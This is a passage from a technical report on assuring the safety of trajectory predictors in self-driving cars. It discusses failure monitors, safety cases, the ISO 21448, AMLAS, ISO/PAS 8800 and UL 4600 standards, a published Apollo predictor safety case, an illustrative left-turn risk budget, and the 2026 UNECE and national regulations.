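**Errors that affect the plan.** A monitor that adds up distance errors would, like the benchmark scores, give more weight to the harmless error about the car pulling away in the next lane than to the dangerous one about the pedestrian at the kerb. It could instead track the forecast gap minus the real gap, which is the quantity that Chang and Ahmed calibrate. The car would then add nothing, because the gap beside it has not changed, and the pedestrian would add half a metre. Farid, Veer and colleagues proposed a monitor based on the same idea in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). It measures how forecast errors affect the planner's cost and raises an alarm only for the harmful ones.

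Such a monitor still detects an error only after the other road user has moved. It can identify a predictor that keeps failing, for example in a new city or after a bad software update, but it is too late to warn of a single driver who signals right and goes straight. In that case, the car depends on its margins and fail-safe path.

Wang and colleagues argue that a car should also judge how serious a change is and switch to a fallback when necessary. Braking at 4 metres per second squared from 14 metres per second takes about 25 metres. The car would already have travelled 17 metres before the alarm, so it would stop about 41 metres from where it made the first bad forecast.

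## Standards and safety cases

Crash rates, simulated drives and monitor tests measure different things, and no formula combines them into a single score. Developers use them together as evidence in a safety case, which divides one broad claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The top claim might be that a robotaxi is safe enough for the streets of one city. A claim below it might be that the car does not turn left into the path of oncoming traffic, and a claim below that might be that the predictor includes "go straight" among an oncoming driver's possible actions.

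In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) separate arguments about the product from those about how the company developed it, the context of use and the soundness of the reasoning. They note that automated driving lacks explicit requirements for how to write these arguments, so two developers with similar evidence may produce very different safety cases.

### Hazards without a fault

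ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming error. A forecast can be dangerously wrong even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

ISO 21448 distinguishes a functional insufficiency, a weakness in a system's specification or performance, from a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the weakness. In Zoox's Las Vegas collision, the predictor was too confident that a car in a driveway would pull out, and this insufficiency was triggered when the driver crept forward and then stopped.

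*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations. Zoox's driveway case was an unknown hazard until the collision revealed it, and the company then changed the software so that the situation would no longer be hazardous.

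Engineers can write tests for known hazards, but they have to explore to find unknown ones, and then estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazard they have not found. One statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, does this by counting the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet records 1,000 hazardous encounters and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, about 3% of future encounters will be of kinds the fleet has never met. The estimate does not show how dangerous those encounters will be.

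According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. The standard would therefore not cover a driver who weaves on purpose to mislead a predictor, as in the experiments with altered paths.

### A planner analysed under ISO 21448

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies the standard to a planner for German motorways. The planner solves an optimisation problem every 50 milliseconds to find the best path for the next six seconds. The paper examines the planner's conditions of use, algorithm and connections to other components, and lists 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 insufficiencies.

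One triggering condition is a stationary queue just beyond the six-second horizon. A car that brakes at a rate *a* can stop within a horizon of *T* seconds only if its speed is no higher than

$$v_{\max}=aT$$

If the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 24 metres per second, or 86 km/h. The limit falls to 32 km/h on the most slippery road in the original specification, where the car could brake at only about 1.5 metres per second squared. The original design allowed 130 km/h on any road.

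Conrad and Schildbach made the maximum speed depend on the available braking. They also raised the minimum temperature from −20°C to 4°C and restricted the planner to roads with wildlife fences. They added a backup planner on a separate computer, which takes over in certain emergencies when the main planner finds no collision-free path. They required the rest of the system to detect wrong-way drivers and respond with an independent emergency planner.

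The analysis mostly leaves out prediction. It assumes that the planner receives a complete list of moving objects, each with a reliable six-second forecast, and that all its inputs are correct. A supplier may make such assumptions about the rest of the car if the carmaker later checks them. But the conformal prediction results suggest that a predicted region large enough to be reliable over six seconds could block much of the road.

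The planner may also wait indefinitely where two lanes merge and nobody clearly has priority. Conrad and Schildbach conclude that it would need to model how other drivers respond, which they leave to future research. They did not run the simulations needed to confirm the hazards they listed, so the study is a good example of how to look for hazards but does not estimate how often they occur.

### Additional guidance for learned components

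A predictor learns from examples, and nobody can specify what it should do for every input, as an engineer can for a brake controller. Its developer therefore has to justify the data and the training as well as the test results. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises this work into six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) tells developers to repeat stages when tests reveal problems. The last column of the table shows how the stages apply to a predictor.

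| Stage | Developer's task | Example for a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identify the vehicle's safety requirements that depend on the component | Do not turn into an oncoming car's path |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable performance | Limit how often forecasts leave out "go straight" |
| 3. Data | Justify the training and test data | Include enough drivers who signal but do not turn |
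| 4. Learning | Train the model and check it on internal test data | Choose between candidate networks |
| 5. Verification | Test it on data that had no influence on training | Score each kind of turn separately |
| 6. Deployment | Test it inside the whole system | Let the planner drive using the forecasts |

Borg and colleagues completed all six stages for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in simulation and under very narrow conditions, but its safety case still required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The team found that simulated training data was especially limited as a source of negative examples, meaning scenes without a pedestrian, and that everyone on the project has to agree on the formula for choosing the final network because it involves important trade-offs. Developers of a predictor would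 face a similar trade-off between missing hazards and braking for improbable ones. But SMIRK is only a partial guide to assuring prediction, because engineers can label whether a pedestrian is in an image but not every path the pedestrian might have taken.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in road vehicles that connects each safety requirement to the design, data and tests that support it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example with a stop-sign detector. Engineers start with the number of signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. They use this number, the stopping distance and the number of camera frames to derive a requirement to detect a sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They then convert this and two other requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, which the detector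 must maintain in rain, fog and glare.

Converting a detector's error rate per frame into an error rate per traffic sign is a weak point because misses may not be independent. If they were, a detector that missed 5% of frames would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 tries, but a branch in front of the sign could make it miss every frame. A motion predictor has the same problem, because a forecast that is wrong now will probably still be wrong a tenth of a second later. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests that requirements can limit the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate.

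UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists what a safety case must address but sets no numerical limits on performance. It also requires indicators that show the developer when the safety case no longer matches events on the road. For example, a safety case might assume that one oncoming driver in 1,000 signals right and goes straight. If data from the fleet show that one in 200 does so, the developer has underestimated the frequency of this hazard by a factor of five, whether or not it has caused a crash.

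### A published safety case for a predictor

The only published safety case devoted to a predictor appears to be the one in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, by Odu, Belle and Wang. It is for the prediction component of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists it, SMIRK and one other as examples of safety cases for learned components in vehicles.

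The team began with ways the predictor could fail, such as giving a path the wrong probability or wrongly deciding that a road user can be ignored. They used these failures to derive four safety goals, including preventing collisions at intersections. They then wrote requirements for the predictor, one of which limits its average displacement error to 0.001 metres.

No predictor could meet that one-millimetre limit. The winner of Waymo's 2024 challenge had a minADE of 0.56 metres, 560 times the limit, and even the labels in recorded driving are not accurate to a millimetre. The team does not show how it derived the limit, specify a time horizon or report a measured error to compare with it.

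The safety case for the predictor in Baidu's Apollo also assumes that perception is accurate and that all road users act independently. The second assumption undermines its goal for intersections, where drivers respond to one another. The safety case covers only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, so it contains no argument about the model's training data, training or verification. Two of the researchers rated it highly on criteria such as clarity and structure, but Baidu's engineers had not reviewed it. It shows how to lay out a safety case for a predictor, but it provides almost no evidence that Apollo's forecasts are safe.

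The team also had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, write a version. When given detailed background information, it produced text fairly similar to theirs, scoring 0.82 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. That comparison cannot show whether the argument is correct, because the team's own version contains the impossible limit.

### An illustrative argument for left turns

A more useful requirement would start from the harm that a wrong forecast can cause. Burton writes a safety requirement for a learned component as a contract:

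$$\forall i:\;A(i)\Rightarrow G\bigl(i,M(i)\bigr)$$

The output *M*(*i*) must satisfy the guarantee *G* for every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A*. Nobody can check every input, so the developer sets a minimum probability that the guarantee holds, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs on the road. The failure rate on an unweighted test set can be very different from the weighted rate. Suppose a predictor fails in 20% of cases where a driver signals right and goes straight, and in 0.1% of others. Its failure rate is 2.1% on a test set where the signalling cases make up a tenth of the examples, but 0.12% in real traffic if they make up a thousandth of situations there.

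The following argument is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. The claim is that wrong forecasts cause no more than one crash in 10 million left turns across oncoming traffic, on mapped streets in one city. A forecast counts as bad if it gives less than 1% to what the oncoming driver then does, or gets the timing wrong by enough to make an unsafe turn look safe. The developer divides the permitted crashes among three classes of driver and calculates

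$$\text{bad forecasts allowed}=\frac{\text{crashes allowed per turn}}{\text{share of turns}\times\text{chance that a bad forecast causes a crash}}$$

| Oncoming driver | Share of turns | Crashes allowed per 100 million turns | Chance that a bad forecast causes a crash | Bad forecasts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what lane, speed and signal suggest | 99.89% | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
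| Signals right but goes straight | 0.1% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| Drives far above the speed limit | 0.01% | 2 | 1 in 100 | 2% |

By the rule of three, the developer could support the figures in the last column with 6,000, 100 and 150 independent cases respectively, if none had a bad forecast. A fleet making 10,000 of these turns a day would encounter 150 speeding drivers in about five months and collect the other cases much sooner. Testing the overall claim directly would take the same fleet about eight years without a crash.

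The argument saves this time by relying on the figures in the fourth column, which are much harder to support. To show that no more than one bad forecast in 10,000 causes a crash, engineers would need about 30,000 bad forecasts with no crash. They could get that many only by inserting errors in simulation. If the true figure for drivers who signal and go straight is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, crashes in that class rise from 3 to 30 per 100 million turns, and the total rises to 37, nearly four times the claimed limit.

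| Evidence | What it supports | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded turns | Shares of turns and rates of bad forecasts | Behaviour missing from the recordings |
| Altered scenes | The forecast depends on relevant road users and the map | How often such changes occur in traffic |
| Simulation with inserted errors | Chance that a bad forecast causes a crash | How real drivers would respond |
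| Reachable sets | The car can still stop if the forecast is wrong | Drivers who exceed the assumed limits |
| Monitoring on the road | The shares and error rates still hold | Events too rare to have occurred since the last update |

The argument also assumes that perception detects the oncoming car in time and that the planner considers every future with a probability of at least 1%. Retraining the predictor would require new tests of its forecasts, and a new planner would require new simulations. The three classes have to cover everything that can happen, but a pickup towed backwards fits none of them, and tests of the listed classes would not reveal the gap.

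### Testing the component or the whole vehicle

People who favour separate requirements for components want to be able to trace faults. If a self-driving car turns in front of another car, investigators can check whether the forecast met the predictor's requirement and, if it did, examine the planner. Separate requirements also let a developer test a retrained predictor before it goes on the road. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how to divide a numerical safety target for a whole system among its components. *The missing link* (2021) connects the safety of the whole system to requirements on perception, after finding that an earlier example offered no general way to do so.

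The argument for judging only the whole vehicle is that the danger of a forecast depends on how the vehicle uses it. In Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations, the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. A limit on distance error could also reject a predictor whose more accurate probabilities lead to better driving. And a single network like Tesla's has no separate predictor to set requirements for.

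Both arguments are sound, but the objection to component requirements is strongest against limits on distance error. A requirement based on whether a forecast makes an unsafe plan look safe, as in the left-turn example, avoids much of this objection. However, such a requirement depends on the planner, so a supplier cannot certify a predictor once for every car. Where engineers can inspect the forecasts, these requirements are a sensible addition to tests of the whole vehicle, but they cannot replace those tests, because each component may meet its own requirement while the combination fails.

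### What developers publish

The truck developer Aurora has published a framework for its safety case, which *The missing link* describes as covering the whole development process. Waymo has published its crash data and general descriptions of how it decides that a release is ready. These publications show what kinds of evidence the companies consider, but neither company appears to have published a limit on forecast error that a new release must meet.

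### What regulators require

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries use, adopted the first global regulations for automated driving. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether to adopt it.

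Under both texts, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must show this with a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and must have an audited system for managing safety. Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). These could be difficult to meet with simulated drivers that crash far more often than people do.

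Neither text seems to set a limit on forecast error. Mondaq reports that they set no fixed performance metrics, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, found no single "bright-line" measure. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests. A developer could include a requirement for its predictor in the safety case, but would have to choose the number and defend it to an auditor.

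WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules also require vehicles to record safety-relevant data. If the recordings included forecasts, investigators could check whether a wrong forecast preceded a crash.

WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as January 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185, because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object. Mondaq expects the EU to add the regulation to its approval system shortly, which would make compliance a condition of selling self-driving cars there. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

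The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark, requiring the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no limit on forecast error.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law does not require them to submit a safety case before sale. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 proposal for automated vehicles concerned lights and manual controls. NHTSA also plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving. It expects to identify driving skills it can check with objective, repeatable tests, and metrics that predict safety outcomes. Such tests would measure how the vehicle behaves rather than the accuracy of its forecasts.
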